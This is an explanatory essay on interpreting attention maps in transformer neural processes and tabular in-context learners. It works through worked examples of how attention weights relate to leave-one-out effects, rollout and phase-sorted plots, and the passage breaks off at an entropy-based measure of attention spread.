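# Do attention maps show which context points an in-context learner uses?

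## Context points, attention weights and what it means to use a point

An in-context learner is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, that has been trained on many separate tasks. It predicts on a new task from labelled examples in its input, without changing its parameters. Each labelled example is a context point, a pair $(x, y)$, and each input whose label the model must predict is a target point. Transformer neural processes, which researchers apply to curves, images and time series, work this way, as does TabPFN, which takes the rows of a table as its examples. For each target point, the attention mechanism gives every context point a weight between 0 and 1. A target-to-context attention map plots these weights as a grid, with targets as rows and context points as columns. Researchers often read a bright cell as a sign that the model retrieved that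 context point.

Suppose such a model receives measurements from a few cycles of a wave and has to predict a later value, near the top of the next crest. Its attention map has peaks on the context points near the tops of earlier crests and very little weight elsewhere. The obvious interpretation is context retrieval, meaning that the model found the matching places in earlier cycles and copied or averaged their labels. The question is what we can conclude from these peaks.

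Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes*, plotted maps of this kind for two models on one periodic function with 16 context points. In a plain transformer neural process, the weight for many targets fell on the same few context points, wherever the target lay in the cycle. In the modified model, which adds features for the frequencies present in the context, the weight followed the target's position in the cycle. They write that this "suggests" the modification helps attention recover the relevant points. Their benchmark is harder in one way than the imagined wave, because 16 points average at most two per cycle. Inputs run from −2 to 2 and periods from 0.1 to 0.5, so the interval holds 8 to 40 cycles. The task is also interpolation rather than forecasting, since the targets come from the same interval as the context.

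Researchers have read attention maps this way for a few years. *End-to-end symbolic regression with transformers* (2022), a paper on recovering formulas from numerical points, includes maps of individual heads. For a sine function, one head's map has evenly spaced vertical lines, which the paper attributes to the function's periodicity.

### From an average of the context to attention over it

In the standard set-up, each task is an unknown function, and its data are split into a labelled context set and a target set whose labels the model has to predict. Training repeats this over many functions and adjusts the parameters to make the true target labels more probable given the context. The parameters are then fixed, so any information specific to a new function has to come from the context points and the target inputs. It therefore makes sense to ask which context points a prediction used.

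The oldest models in this line have no attention map. *Exploring Convolutional Neural Processes for Weather Downscaling* (2026) describes the simplest of them, the conditional neural process, in three steps. An encoder network turns each context pair into a vector $r_i$. The model averages these vectors into one vector $r$. A decoder network takes $r$ and the target input and outputs a predictive distribution. The average gives each of the $M$ context points the same weight, $1/M$, whatever the target.

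Averaging loses information. *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) gives a two-point example. If the encoder passes each pair through unchanged, the contexts $\{(0,1),(2,1)\}$ and $\{(0.5,0.5),(1.5,1.5)\}$ both average to $(1,1)$, so the decoder must predict the same thing for both. A wider encoder can separate these two contexts, but Young proves that with one-dimensional inputs and labels, any encoder of width $d$ gives some different contexts the same average once the context holds more than $d/2$ points.

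In *Attentive Neural Processes*, Kim, Mnih and colleagues (2019) addressed underfitting in neural processes, whose predictions were inaccurate even at the context points they had just received. They suspected that averaging was the cause, because equal weights make it hard for the decoder to learn which context points matter for a given target. They replaced the average with a weighted sum whose weights depend on the target, which made it possible to map how much weight each target gives to each context point. If all the weights are equal, the model reduces to a plain neural process.

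They also compared ways of setting the weights. One used plain distance between inputs and underfitted much as the average did. Another compared learned representations of the inputs, and its mean predictions passed close to almost all the context points. In the wave example, a crest three cycles back is far away by plain distance. It can only count as near in a learned representation that encodes phase, meaning position within the cycle.

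Transformer neural processes also let the context points attend to one another. (Kim and colleagues' full design already allowed this, but they left it out of their one-dimensional experiments.) Nguyen and Grover (2022), in *Transformer Neural Processes*, turn each context pair into a single token, the vector that a transformer processes, and each target into a token with a zero in place of the label. They drop the positional encodings that mark word order in a language model, so shuffling the context points doesn't change the predictions. An analyst can therefore reorder the columns of a map, by phase for instance, without misrepresenting the model.

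Young asks of each version in the progression, "what information about the context can reach the prediction?" In the conditional version, only an average of the context reaches it. Attention from the target reweights the context points, but each score depends only on the target and one context point. When context points attend to each other, each point's token takes in information from the others before the target attends to it. This makes the map harder to interpret, because after the first layer the token in the column for context point 3 no longer holds information about context point 3 only.

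### Queries, keys, values and the mask

For a target $t$ and context points $1,\dots,M$, one attention head computes

$$\alpha_{ti}=\frac{\exp\left(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp\left(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)},\qquad o_t=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_{ti}\,v_i .$$

The head computes the query $q_t$ from the target's token and the key $k_i$ from the token of context point $i$. Both are vectors with $d_k$ entries, and their dot product scores how well they match. The value $v_i$ is a third vector, the content that moves from the context point to the target if the weight is large. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. An attention map plots $\alpha_{ti}$ but not $v_i$.

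Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 3, 1 and 1 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and so do scores of −7, −9 and −9. A head's weights must sum to 1 even if no context point matches well, so the largest weight marks the best available match, which is not necessarily a good one.

A layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values, and mixes their outputs. Then a small feed-forward network processes every token separately. *Scalable Spatiotemporal Inference with Biased Scan Attention Transformer Neural Processes* (2025) describes the usual block, in which residual connections add the output of these steps to the token's existing vector instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The prediction comes from the target's sum after the last layer. That sum includes the original embedding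 and the contributions of every head and feed-forward network at every layer, and a map of one head covers just one of those contributions.

A mask determines which tokens may attend to which. In Nguyen and Grover's diagonal variant, which Chen and colleagues also use, context points attend to context points, and a target attends to all the context points but to no other target. In the general scheme in *Translation Equivariant Transformer Neural Processes* (2024), too, a target's final token depends only on the context and the target's own input. Each row of the map therefore belongs to a separate prediction, and adding or removing other targets does not change it. But in Nguyen and Grover's autoregressive variant, targets also attend to earlier targets and their labels, so a map restricted to context columns omits part of what the prediction draws on.

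In the simplest possible model, the attention map is closely related to the prediction. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) considers a single layer with one head and no embedding, normalisation or residual connection, and interprets the attention weight as a measure of similarity between the target and a context row, as in kernel regression. The paper presents this model only as intuition, and the interpretation may not hold in working models, which have many layers.

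### Rows and columns in tabular models

Tabular models use a similar design. A prior-fitted network, an approach that goes back to *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), learns from synthetic datasets instead of real ones. The first TabPFN trained on about 10 million of them, according to Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024). Given a new training table and unlabelled test rows, it predicts in a single forward pass. Each row is one token, so a context point is a training row. Training rows attend to one another and test rows attend only to training rows, which is the diagonal mask again.

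Later versions split the table more finely. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) explains that TabPFNv2 has a token for every cell and alternates two kinds of attention. Row attention moves information between examples within a column, and feature attention moves it between columns within an example. TabICLv2, a rival model, first compresses each row into a single vector and then runs attention over those vectors. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports that the regression version of TabPFN-2.5 has 18 layers with 3 heads, and that each layer runs attention between examples before attention between features.

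Only row attention bears directly on which context points a model uses, but a heatmap of feature attention looks much the same, so the two are easy to confuse. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) contains heatmaps of TabPFN's attention between features, averaged over rows and heads, for a dataset with two informative columns and a number of random ones. By the last layer, the weight is concentrated on the two informative columns. This finding is about columns, and averaging over rows has removed any information about which training rows mattered.

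Per-cell models add another difficulty because row attention runs separately within each column, so each head at each layer has one row map per column. A plot of a single map therefore shows either one column's map or an average across columns. Feature attention then carries the information each cell has gathered to the other cells in its row.

### Three senses of "uses"

The claim that a model uses a context point can mean at least three things: some head gives the point a large weight (reading), information from the point reaches the output by some route (transmission), or the prediction would change if the point were changed or removed (dependence). People confuse these without noticing, but some of them can be true of a model when others are not.

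The target can attend to a context point without that point's information reaching the output. This happens if the point's value vector contributes nothing to the output, or if a later layer cancels the contribution. Information can also reach the output from a context point A whose column in the last layer's attention map has no weight. For example, another context point B can attend to A in an early layer, and the target can then attend to B in the last layer.

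In the modified model of Chen and colleagues, context points can influence the prediction by an even shorter route. Before any attention, the model estimates the strength of each frequency from sums over all the context labels, then uses these estimates to build features that go into every token's embedding, including the targets'. A context point could have almost no weight at any head in any layer and still influence the prediction through those features. So although this model's map looks the most like retrieval, even a map with perfect phase alignment does not show every point that influenced the prediction.

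Dependence requires a comparison between two runs of the model. The simplest is the leave-one-out effect, the change in a prediction when one context point is removed and the model is run again:

$$\Delta_i(x_*)=f(x_*;D_C)-f\left(x_*;D_C\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\right),$$

where $D_C$ is the context set and $f$ the predicted value at the target input $x_*$. For most machine-learning models this would mean retraining. Rundel and colleagues point out that TabPFN needs only another forward pass. They use leave-one-out to measure the change in predictive performance, whereas the definition above concerns one prediction at one target.

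Even in a toy model the leave-one-out effect is not the attention weight. Take one head whose values are the labels themselves and whose output is the prediction $\hat y=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i$, and let the keys depend on the inputs alone. Removing point $i$ leaves the other scores untouched, so the remaining weights grow in proportion, and a little algebra gives

$$\Delta_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(y_i-\hat y).$$

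In the wave example, suppose three context points on earlier crests each have label 0.80 and weight 0.3, and one point in a trough has label −0.60 and weight 0.1. The prediction is 0.66. Removing one crest point lowers it to 0.60, a change of 0.06. Removing the trough point raises it to 0.80, a change of 0.14, which is more than twice as large even though the point has a third of the weight. Removing one crest point has little effect because the other two have the same label, but removing all three lowers the prediction to −0.60. Points with small individual effects can therefore have a large joint effect. Kim and colleagues made a similar point when they remarked that, if many context points overlap, a target need only put high weight on one or a few of them.

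In this toy, the attention weight gives the exact effect of changing a point's label. If a crest label rises by 0.10, the prediction rises by 0.03, which is the weight times the change. Removing the point has a different effect, so it has to be clear whether a test changes or removes points before anyone compares its result with an attention map. With several layers, or with keys that depend on the labels, the weight no longer gives the exact effect of even a small label change.

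An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the prediction, and plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. A person predicting the wave by hand would look at the earlier crests, so a map with its peaks there is highly plausible. It would be just as convincing if the model's prediction did not depend on those crests. This distinction was central to a dispute that began in 2019 over attention as explanation in language models. Biloš and colleagues use "faithful" differently, for a simple rule that closely reproduces a model's predictions and still holds under an intervention, and they state that such rules are not claims about the internal computation.

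Different kinds of evidence address different senses of "use". Attention maps, whether sorted by phase or plotted head by head, are evidence of reading. Theorems about what an architecture can represent identify possible routes for transmission, but not which ones a trained model takes. Deleting, relabelling or moving context points measures dependence but does not identify the route. To connect reading with the output, an experimenter has to intervene inside the model, for example by replacing a head's attention weights with equal ones and checking whether the prediction changes, or trace what the head writes into the residual stream through the later layers. A surrogate rule, such as an attention-weighted vote over labels, tests whether the attention weights are enough to reproduce the predictions.

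None of these alone shows which algorithm the model runs. One model might copy labels from earlier crests, while another fits a sine curve to all the points. Both would change their predictions if a crest label changed, and either might attend most to the crests. Changing the label of a context point halfway down a slope should distinguish them, because it would shift the fitted curve and therefore that model's prediction at the next crest, but would not change the copying model's prediction.

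## What the mathematics lets an attention weight mean

An attention weight has an exact meaning in the toy model introduced earlier, with one head, one layer and the context labels as values:

$$\hat y_t=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_{ti}\,y_i .$$

Statisticians call this kernel regression, or the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, after two papers from 1964. A kernel $K(x_t,x_i)$ is a function that is large when two inputs are similar, and the estimator averages the labels with weights proportional to it. Softmax attention does the same, with the exponential of the score as its kernel. Conversely, Young proves that an attentive neural process can approximate kernel regression with any continuous kernel to any accuracy.

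What counts as similar depends on the queries and keys. If they all have length 1, their dot product is $q^\top k=1-\lVert q-k\rVert^2/2$. Softmax ignores the constant, so the weight falls off with distance like a Gaussian bell curve. (If the keys differ in length, each weight also has a factor that depends on the key alone, and a context point can collect more weight than its distance to the target warrants.)

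Now suppose the model places every input on a circle, at an angle equal to its phase. The dot product becomes the cosine of the phase difference $\varphi_i$, and the weight is proportional to $\exp(w\cos\varphi_i)$, where $w$ sets how sharp the peaks are. A matching point one cycle back gets the same weight as one five cycles back. For this model, it is correct to read a phase-aligned map as retrieval. The frequency features that Chen and colleagues add in their spectral transformer neural process could help a model build such an embedding.

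Because the prediction is an average of the context labels, it cannot be higher than the largest label or lower than the smallest. A model that predicts a crest higher than any label in its context must be doing something other than averaging labels.

### Changing a label, moving a point, removing a point

When the queries and keys depend only on the inputs, the attention weight $\alpha_{ti}$ equals $\partial\hat y_t/\partial y_i$, the exact effect of a change in label $y_i$ on the prediction $\hat y_t$.

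The leave-one-out formula takes a few more steps to derive. Drop the index $t$, write $e_i$ for the exponential of point $i$'s score, and let $S$ be the sum of all the $e_j$, so that $\alpha_i=e_i/S$. Removing point $i$ takes $e_iy_i$ out of the numerator and $e_i$ out of the denominator:

$$\hat y_{-i}=\frac{S\hat y-e_iy_i}{S-e_i}=\frac{\hat y-\alpha_iy_i}{1-\alpha_i},\qquad \Delta_i=\hat y-\hat y_{-i}=\frac{\alpha_i\,(y_i-\hat y)}{1-\alpha_i}.$$

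The factor $y_i-\hat y$ means that a point whose label equals the prediction has no leave-one-out effect, however large its weight.

Moving a context point changes its score $s_i$ rather than its label, so a third quantity matters, the derivative of the prediction with respect to that score. Differentiating the softmax gives $\partial\hat y/\partial s_i=\alpha_i(y_i-\hat y)$. Suppose context points A, B and C have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and labels 2, 2 and 7. The prediction is 2.5 and the derivatives are −0.3, −0.15 and 0.45, so the prediction is most sensitive to the score of C, the point with the smallest weight.

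| Context point | Weight (effect per unit of label) | Label | Prediction without the point | Leave-one-out effect | Effect per unit of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 3.25 | −0.75 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.71 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.1 | 7 | 2.00 | +0.50 | +0.45 |

C has a third of B's weight but more than twice B's leave-one-out effect. A small change to C's score also has a larger effect than the same change to any other point's score. An attention map ranks the points correctly by the effect of changing their labels, but may rank them wrongly by the effect of removing them or slightly changing their scores.

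If the keys depend on the labels, as they can in a transformer neural process from the first layer on, the effect of a label has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial y_i}=\alpha_i+\alpha_i(y_i-\hat y)\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial y_i}.$$

Suppose the head gives outliers less weight, so that C's score falls by 0.3 for each unit its label rises. The effect of C's label on the prediction is then $0.1-0.45\times0.3=-0.035$. A small increase in the label therefore lowers the prediction, even though C's attention weight is positive, as softmax weights always are.

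### Value vectors, heads and later computation

A working head adds up vectors instead of labels. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write its output as

$$o_t=\sum_i\alpha_{ti}\,f(h_i),\qquad f(h)=(hW^V+b^V)\,W^O,$$

where $h_i$ is the token at position $i$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value, and $W^O$ maps that value into the residual stream. In place of the weight they plot $\lVert\alpha_{ti}f(h_i)\rVert$, the length of the vector that the head adds. This corrects a map in which a large weight multiplies a very short vector.

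Kobayashi and colleagues tested the idea on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 sequences from Wikipedia. In the head where the lengths $\lVert f(h)\rVert$ varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The marker that separates two passages received very large weights but contributed little. Its weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. They take this as support for an earlier suggestion that a head can do nothing by attending to the separator. Softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, and weight placed on the separator has little effect on the output. An in-context learner could use a context point with a short value vector in the same way, and its attention map would then show a bright column for a point that contributes almost nothing.

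However, the length of a weighted vector doesn't measure the point's effect on the output. In the example with A, B and C, the norm-weighted values are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.7, which happens to put C above B. Subtracting 2 from every label changes these values to 0, 0 and 0.5 but leaves every leave-one-out effect the same. In general, adding the same vector to every $f(h_i)$ changes all the lengths, but it shifts the head's output by that vector whatever the weights are, so the shift carries no information about which points mattered. Norm weighting also ignores direction, so it misses cases where two long vectors cancel or point along a direction that the rest of the model never uses.

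When a model has several heads, their contributions can easily cancel. Suppose one head's values are the labels, a second head's values are the labels with their signs reversed, and the model adds the two outputs. The first head's weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.8, 0 and 0.2 (strictly, a softmax weight can only come close to 0). A map averaged over heads shows 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15, but the effects of the three labels on the prediction are 0, 0.1 and −0.1. The first point has by far the largest average weight but no effect, and the other two act in opposite directions. Trained heads may not cancel like this, but averaging over heads discards the information needed to check. Kim and colleagues used eight heads in their multi-head attentive neural process and found that its predictions were smoother than those of plain dot-product attention, so even in a model with a single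 layer of cross-attention, no single head's map has to match the prediction.

The heads' combined output is then added to the target's token in the residual stream, and it may be small compared with what is already there. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the norm analysis to the residual connection and the normalisation step that rescales each token. They found that, in language models that fill in hidden words, mixing between tokens changed the intermediate representations less than earlier work had assumed. In-context learners differ in that a target's token starts without a label, so in a standard transformer neural process any information about the context labels has to reach it through attention at some layer. A small contribution at one layer therefore doesn't make attention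 dispensable, because the important transfer may have happened at a layer that wasn't plotted.

Attention is followed by feed-forward networks, also called MLPs. If such a network $g$ acts on a single weighted average $r$ of the labels, the effect of each label becomes $\alpha_i\,g'(r)$. Every weight has the same multiplier, so the weights still rank the labels by the effect of small changes. This ranking can fail for removals. Suppose the network caps the average at 2.4, which it can do with a single ReLU (a unit that sets negative numbers to zero). With A, B and C present, the average is 2.5 and the output is 2.4. Removing A or B raises the average and leaves the output at 2.4, but removing C lowers both to 2.0. Small changes to any label have no effect, and the only point whose removal matters is the one with the smallest weight. If the head passes on a vector instead of a single average,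 the network can multiply different points by different amounts, so the weights may not correctly rank even the effects of small label changes.

### After the context points have exchanged information

When context points attend to one another, their tokens mix, and the last layer's peak can land on the wrong example. Consider a simplified two-layer model in which the context points exchange labels in the first layer and the target attends to them in the second. Let $B$ be the matrix of first-layer weights and $a$ the row of second-layer weights. The prediction is $aBy$, so the effects of the original labels are the entries of $aB$, not those of $a$. With

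$$a=(0.8,\;0.1,\;0.1),\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad aB=(0.10,\;0.73,\;0.17),$$

the last layer's map has its peak at position 1, while the prediction depends mostly on example 2. After the first layer, 80% of what position 1 holds comes from example 2, so a late weight on position 1 is mostly a weight on example 2.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed an approximate correction called attention rollout. It averages the attention matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ of each layer over heads, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results from the first layer upwards:

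$$A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12W^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12I,\qquad R^{(\ell)}=A^{(\ell)}R^{(\ell-1)},\qquad R^{(1)}=A^{(1)}.$$

The rows of $R$ still sum to 1, and its columns now refer to the original inputs. The factor ½ comes from renormalising after adding the identity, not from measuring the model. In the case above, the three examples get shares of 0.10, 0.73 and 0.17 without a residual connection. If half of each context token survives the first layer, the shares are 0.45, 0.42 and 0.14, and if nine tenths survive, they are 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. Which example gets the largest share therefore depends on the surviving proportion, which rollout sets to ½ by assumption.

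Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a transformer with 6 layers and 8 heads that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw attention, the map people usually plot. Rollout raised the correlation to 0.71, although raw attention in the first layer, before any mixing, already reached 0.69. On a pre-trained sentiment classifier, where they compared attention with gradients, rollout raised the last layer's correlation only from 0.09 to 0.13. They also tried attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest flow from a position back to an input. It did about as well as rollout in the last layer and better in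 the middle ones.

Both methods use only the attention weights, so they have all the same problems with values, signs and feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which studies regression transformers that attend between features, therefore uses "information flow" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for how the hidden states evolve. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout in an image classifier is the same whichever class is being explained. Likewise, an in-context learner that outputs a mean and a variance would have one rollout map for both, even if different context points determined them. Each row of $R^{(\ell)}$ is also a weighted average of the rows of $R^{(\ell-1)}$, so the rows tend to grow more alike with every layer. In a deep model, rollout may give all targets much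 the same map even when their own attention differs.

Rollout also can't represent a negative effect, which ordinary prediction methods often need. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for curves, predicts with a weighted sum of labels in which each weight takes account of how the context points overlap. For two context points and a kernel that equals 1 at distance zero, the formula that Young gives for the weight on the first point reduces to

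$$w_1=\frac{k_1-c\,k_2}{1-c^2},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the kernel values between the target and each context point, and $c$ is the kernel value between the two context points. Put $x_1$, $x_2$ and the target in a row at equal distances, and use a Gaussian kernel that equals 0.8 between neighbours. Between $x_1$ and the target it is then about 0.41. The weights come out at about −0.64 on the far point and 1.31 on the near one. Raising the far label lowers the prediction, because it makes the trend towards the target less steep. Young proves that attention from the target alone can't reproduce such weights in general, since each score compares the target with one context point and ignores the others.

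Attention among context points supplies the missing comparison. Under simplifying assumptions (attention that depends only on input positions, residual connections, and values multiplied by one number per layer), Young shows that $L$ layers multiply the context representations by a polynomial of degree $L$ in the attention matrix. The squared term covers routes through one intermediate point, the cubed term covers routes through two, and so on. For a given accuracy, the number of layers a transformer needs to approximate the Gaussian process grows with $\sqrt\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number. $\kappa$ is large when context points nearly duplicate one another, and is 9 in the two-point example. This result describes what a transformer can represent, and a trained one may do something else. But if a model does work this way, much of the calculation happens between context points,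 in cells that a target-to-context map leaves out.

### What different algorithms would put on the map

If attention weights alone don't determine the algorithm, one can start from an algorithm and work out what its attention map would look like. *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, by Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, comes closest to the retrieval story. It studies a single softmax head whose values are the labels, and proves that training sets the width of an attention window around the target. The window narrows when the training functions are steep or the context is large, and widens when the labels are noisy, because averaging over more points cancels noise. The theorem assumes inputs on a sphere, up to a linear stretching, functions that are linear or have a single bend, and training that reaches the minimum of the expected loss.

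For a wave, the map would then have a single bump around the target in ordinary input space, because a head of this kind doesn't represent cycles. In one of the paper's experiments, a head trained on straight-line functions predicted cosines of the same maximum steepness well, while heads trained on cosines ten times steeper or ten times flatter did badly on the same test. So the head had learned a window width, and training on cosines didn't help. Peaks at matching phases require an embedding that brings those points together, which the queries and keys in this model can't build because they are linear functions of the input. A second theorem in the paper comes closer, showing that the head learns to ignore input directions that never affect the label, much as a head might ignore which cycle a point belongs to. But the theorem assumes linear functions, and either noise-free labels or a context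 of only two points.

Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, prove that the same one-layer design can learn something close to outright retrieval. Their inputs come from $K$ well-separated clusters, the labels have no noise, and the values are the labels by construction. During training, the total weight on context points from the target's own cluster approaches 1, but the individual weights can still be tiny. With 1,000 context points spread over 10 clusters, about 100 points share the weight and each gets roughly 0.01. Removing one of them does not change the prediction, since the other 99 have the same label. An attention map can therefore look faint in every cell even when retrieval is perfect, and you have to add up the weights in each cluster to see the pattern.

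A different account starts from gradient descent, the procedure that fits a model by taking repeated small steps to reduce its error. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, consider linear attention, which uses the raw dot products without the softmax. They choose the matrices of one such layer by hand so that it performs exactly one step of gradient descent on a linear model of the context. Starting from zero coefficients and with step size $\eta$, the prediction is

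$$\hat y_t=\frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i\,x_i^\top x_t .$$

For context inputs −2, 1 and 3, labels −4, 2 and 6 (twice the input), and a target at 1, setting $\eta/M=1/14$ gives a prediction of exactly 2. The coefficients on the three labels are −0.14, 0.07 and 0.21. The context point at the target's position has the smallest coefficient in absolute value, a third of the coefficient for the point at 3. This map has nonzero weights on all the points, larger weights on more distant inputs in the same direction, and one negative weight. Collins and colleagues add that linear attention can't narrow to a window, because rescaling its scores leaves their ratios unchanged.

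In that formula, one gradient step and a kernel-weighted sum of labels are the same calculation. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the kernel view is limited because it covers only one layer. In their construction, each layer also updates the context tokens, replacing every label with the error that remains after the step, so a cell in a later layer's map weights the remaining error on example $i$ rather than its original label. In the example, the first step fits all three points perfectly, so the errors passed to a second layer are all zero. The points' inputs haven't changed, so if the second layer uses the same query and key matrices, its map is identical to the first layer's, but the second layer contributes nothing to the prediction.

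The evidence that training finds this algorithm is strong for small linear models. The main tests used 10 noise-free context points with 10-dimensional inputs. A trained one-layer model's predictions matched those of the gradient step, including on unfamiliar inputs, and its weights matched after a correction for scale. Five-layer models beat plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs. The match was worse with softmax attention and normalisation. In a separate test, inputs and labels arrived as separate tokens, and the first layer learned to copy each label into the token next to it. High attention weights in such a layer reflect this copying and don't measure a context point's relevance to a target.

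Curved functions need features. von Oswald and colleagues put a feed-forward network before the attention layer, so that the gradient step fits a linear model on transformed inputs, and they tested this on sine waves with a fixed period. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, make attention itself build the features. In their construction, early layers compute powers of each input, $1,x,x^2,\dots,x^d$, or pieces of a spline, and a final linear attention layer approximates the least-squares fit to all the context points:

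$$\hat y_t=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i\,v(x_i)^\top\Sigma^{-1}v(x_t),$$

where $v(x)$ lists the features and $\Sigma$ is the average of $v(x)v(x)^\top$ over the input distribution. For straight lines and inputs spread evenly over −1 to 1, the coefficient on each label is $(1+3x_ix_t)/M$. A target at 0 gives every context point the same weight. Its map would be completely flat even though the model was using all of the context, and using it correctly. For a target at 1, the coefficients run from $-2/M$ at the far end to $4/M$ at the near end. In the early layers, attention only does arithmetic on selected entries, so a bright cell there doesn't mark a context point as relevant to the target.

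The guarantee assumes functions close to polynomials of a fixed degree, bounded inputs whose features aren't nearly redundant, and labels without noise. The construction also needs more heads as the context grows, though a fixed set of four scaled similarly in the experiments. A larger obstacle for this use is the construction's reliance on positional encodings to single out entries, because Nguyen and Grover's transformer neural processes leave them out. Hsu and colleagues found that an ordinary softmax transformer reached about the same error on fourth-degree polynomials, but that doesn't show that it builds the same features.

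For the wave, these accounts can agree on where the peaks are. Take 16 context points spread evenly over the phases of a sine wave with height 1 and a known period, and a target at a crest. The first model is the kernel average on a circle, with sharpness $w=2$. The other two use a constant, a sine and a cosine as features. One takes a single gradient step with $\eta=1$, and the other computes the full least-squares fit. Their coefficients on a context label are:

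| Algorithm | Same phase as target | Quarter cycle away | Half cycle away | Prediction at the crest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel average | 0.203 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| One gradient step | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Least-squares fit | 0.188 | 0.063 | −0.063 | 1.00 |

All three have their maximum at the target's own phase, where the kernel average and the full fit differ by less than a tenth. Someone looking only at the peaks would call both of them retrieval, but they differ at the troughs. Raising a trough label by 0.4 raises the kernel average by about 0.0015, leaves the gradient step unchanged and lowers the fitted crest by 0.025. The full fit therefore gives that label a negative coefficient, which a softmax map can't show directly because its weights are never negative. A transformer would have to produce the negative coefficient by other means, such as a second head whose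 values have the opposite sign, and a plot of the first head alone would still show only peaks at the crests.

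## Inspecting maps by phase sorting and head-by-head plots

An attention map usually lists the context points in order of their inputs. If a head attends to points at the same place in several cycles, its weight falls in distant columns, and with many short cycles the row can look random. Phase sorting reorders the columns so that points from the same place in different cycles are adjacent.

To make such a plot, an analyst picks a layer and a head, runs the model on one task and saves the weight from every target to every context point. (In some implementations a target may also attend to itself. The context columns then sum to less than 1, and it is worth reporting how much is missing.) The phase of a context point is its input modulo the period $P$:

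$$\phi_i=x_i \bmod P=x_i-P\left\lfloor \frac{x_i}{P}\right\rfloor .$$

The brackets round down, even for negative numbers, so with a period of 2 the input −0.3 has phase 1.7. The analyst then sorts the columns by increasing phase and compares the result with the map ordered by $x$.

Suppose the period is 2 and the target is at 5.3, which gives it phase 1.3. There are eight context points, and one head gives them these weights:

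| Column after sorting | Context input | Phase | Column before sorting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 8 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 6 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 7 | 0.04 |

When the columns are ordered by $x$, the row has two separate peaks, in columns 3 and 6. Sorting by phase brings them together in columns 5 and 6, at the target's phase. These two points hold 0.74 of the weight, compared with 0.25 under uniform attention. Closeness alone doesn't explain the row, because the nearest context point, at 4.6, gets only 0.06.

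Phase is cyclic, so sorting columns by phase can put the points at 0.1 and 1.9 at opposite ends of the map, even though they are only 0.2 apart. A single peak near phase 0 would likewise split between the two edges. Measuring each phase relative to the target, from half a cycle before it to half a cycle after, avoids this. The columns also have equal widths, whatever the gaps between their phases. Columns 4 and 5 are 0.6 apart, almost a third of a cycle, while columns 5 and 6 have identical phases.

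The period also has to be accurate, because an error in it causes a phase error that grows with every cycle. Chen and colleagues' periodic functions have up to 40 cycles in the interval, so a 1% error in the period can put points at opposite ends of the interval out of phase by 40% of a cycle. The analyst knows the true period of an artificial function but has to estimate it for tides or electricity use, where the cycle may also drift.

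One row also isn't enough to distinguish phase matching from a fixed preference. A head that gave 0.74 of its weight to the inputs 1.3 and 3.3 for every target would produce the same row as above. A second target at 5.9 would separate the two cases. Its phase is 1.9, so a phase-matching head would move its weight to the inputs 1.9 and 3.9, where the fixed head puts only 0.08. It therefore helps to sort the targets by phase too, so that phase matching appears as a diagonal and a fixed preference appears as vertical bands.

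### How many points a head attends to

The eye is poor at judging how concentrated a row is, partly because the colour scale decides what looks bright. A common number for this uses the entropy of the weights, a measure of how spread out they are:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_{ti}\ln\alpha_{ti}\right).$$

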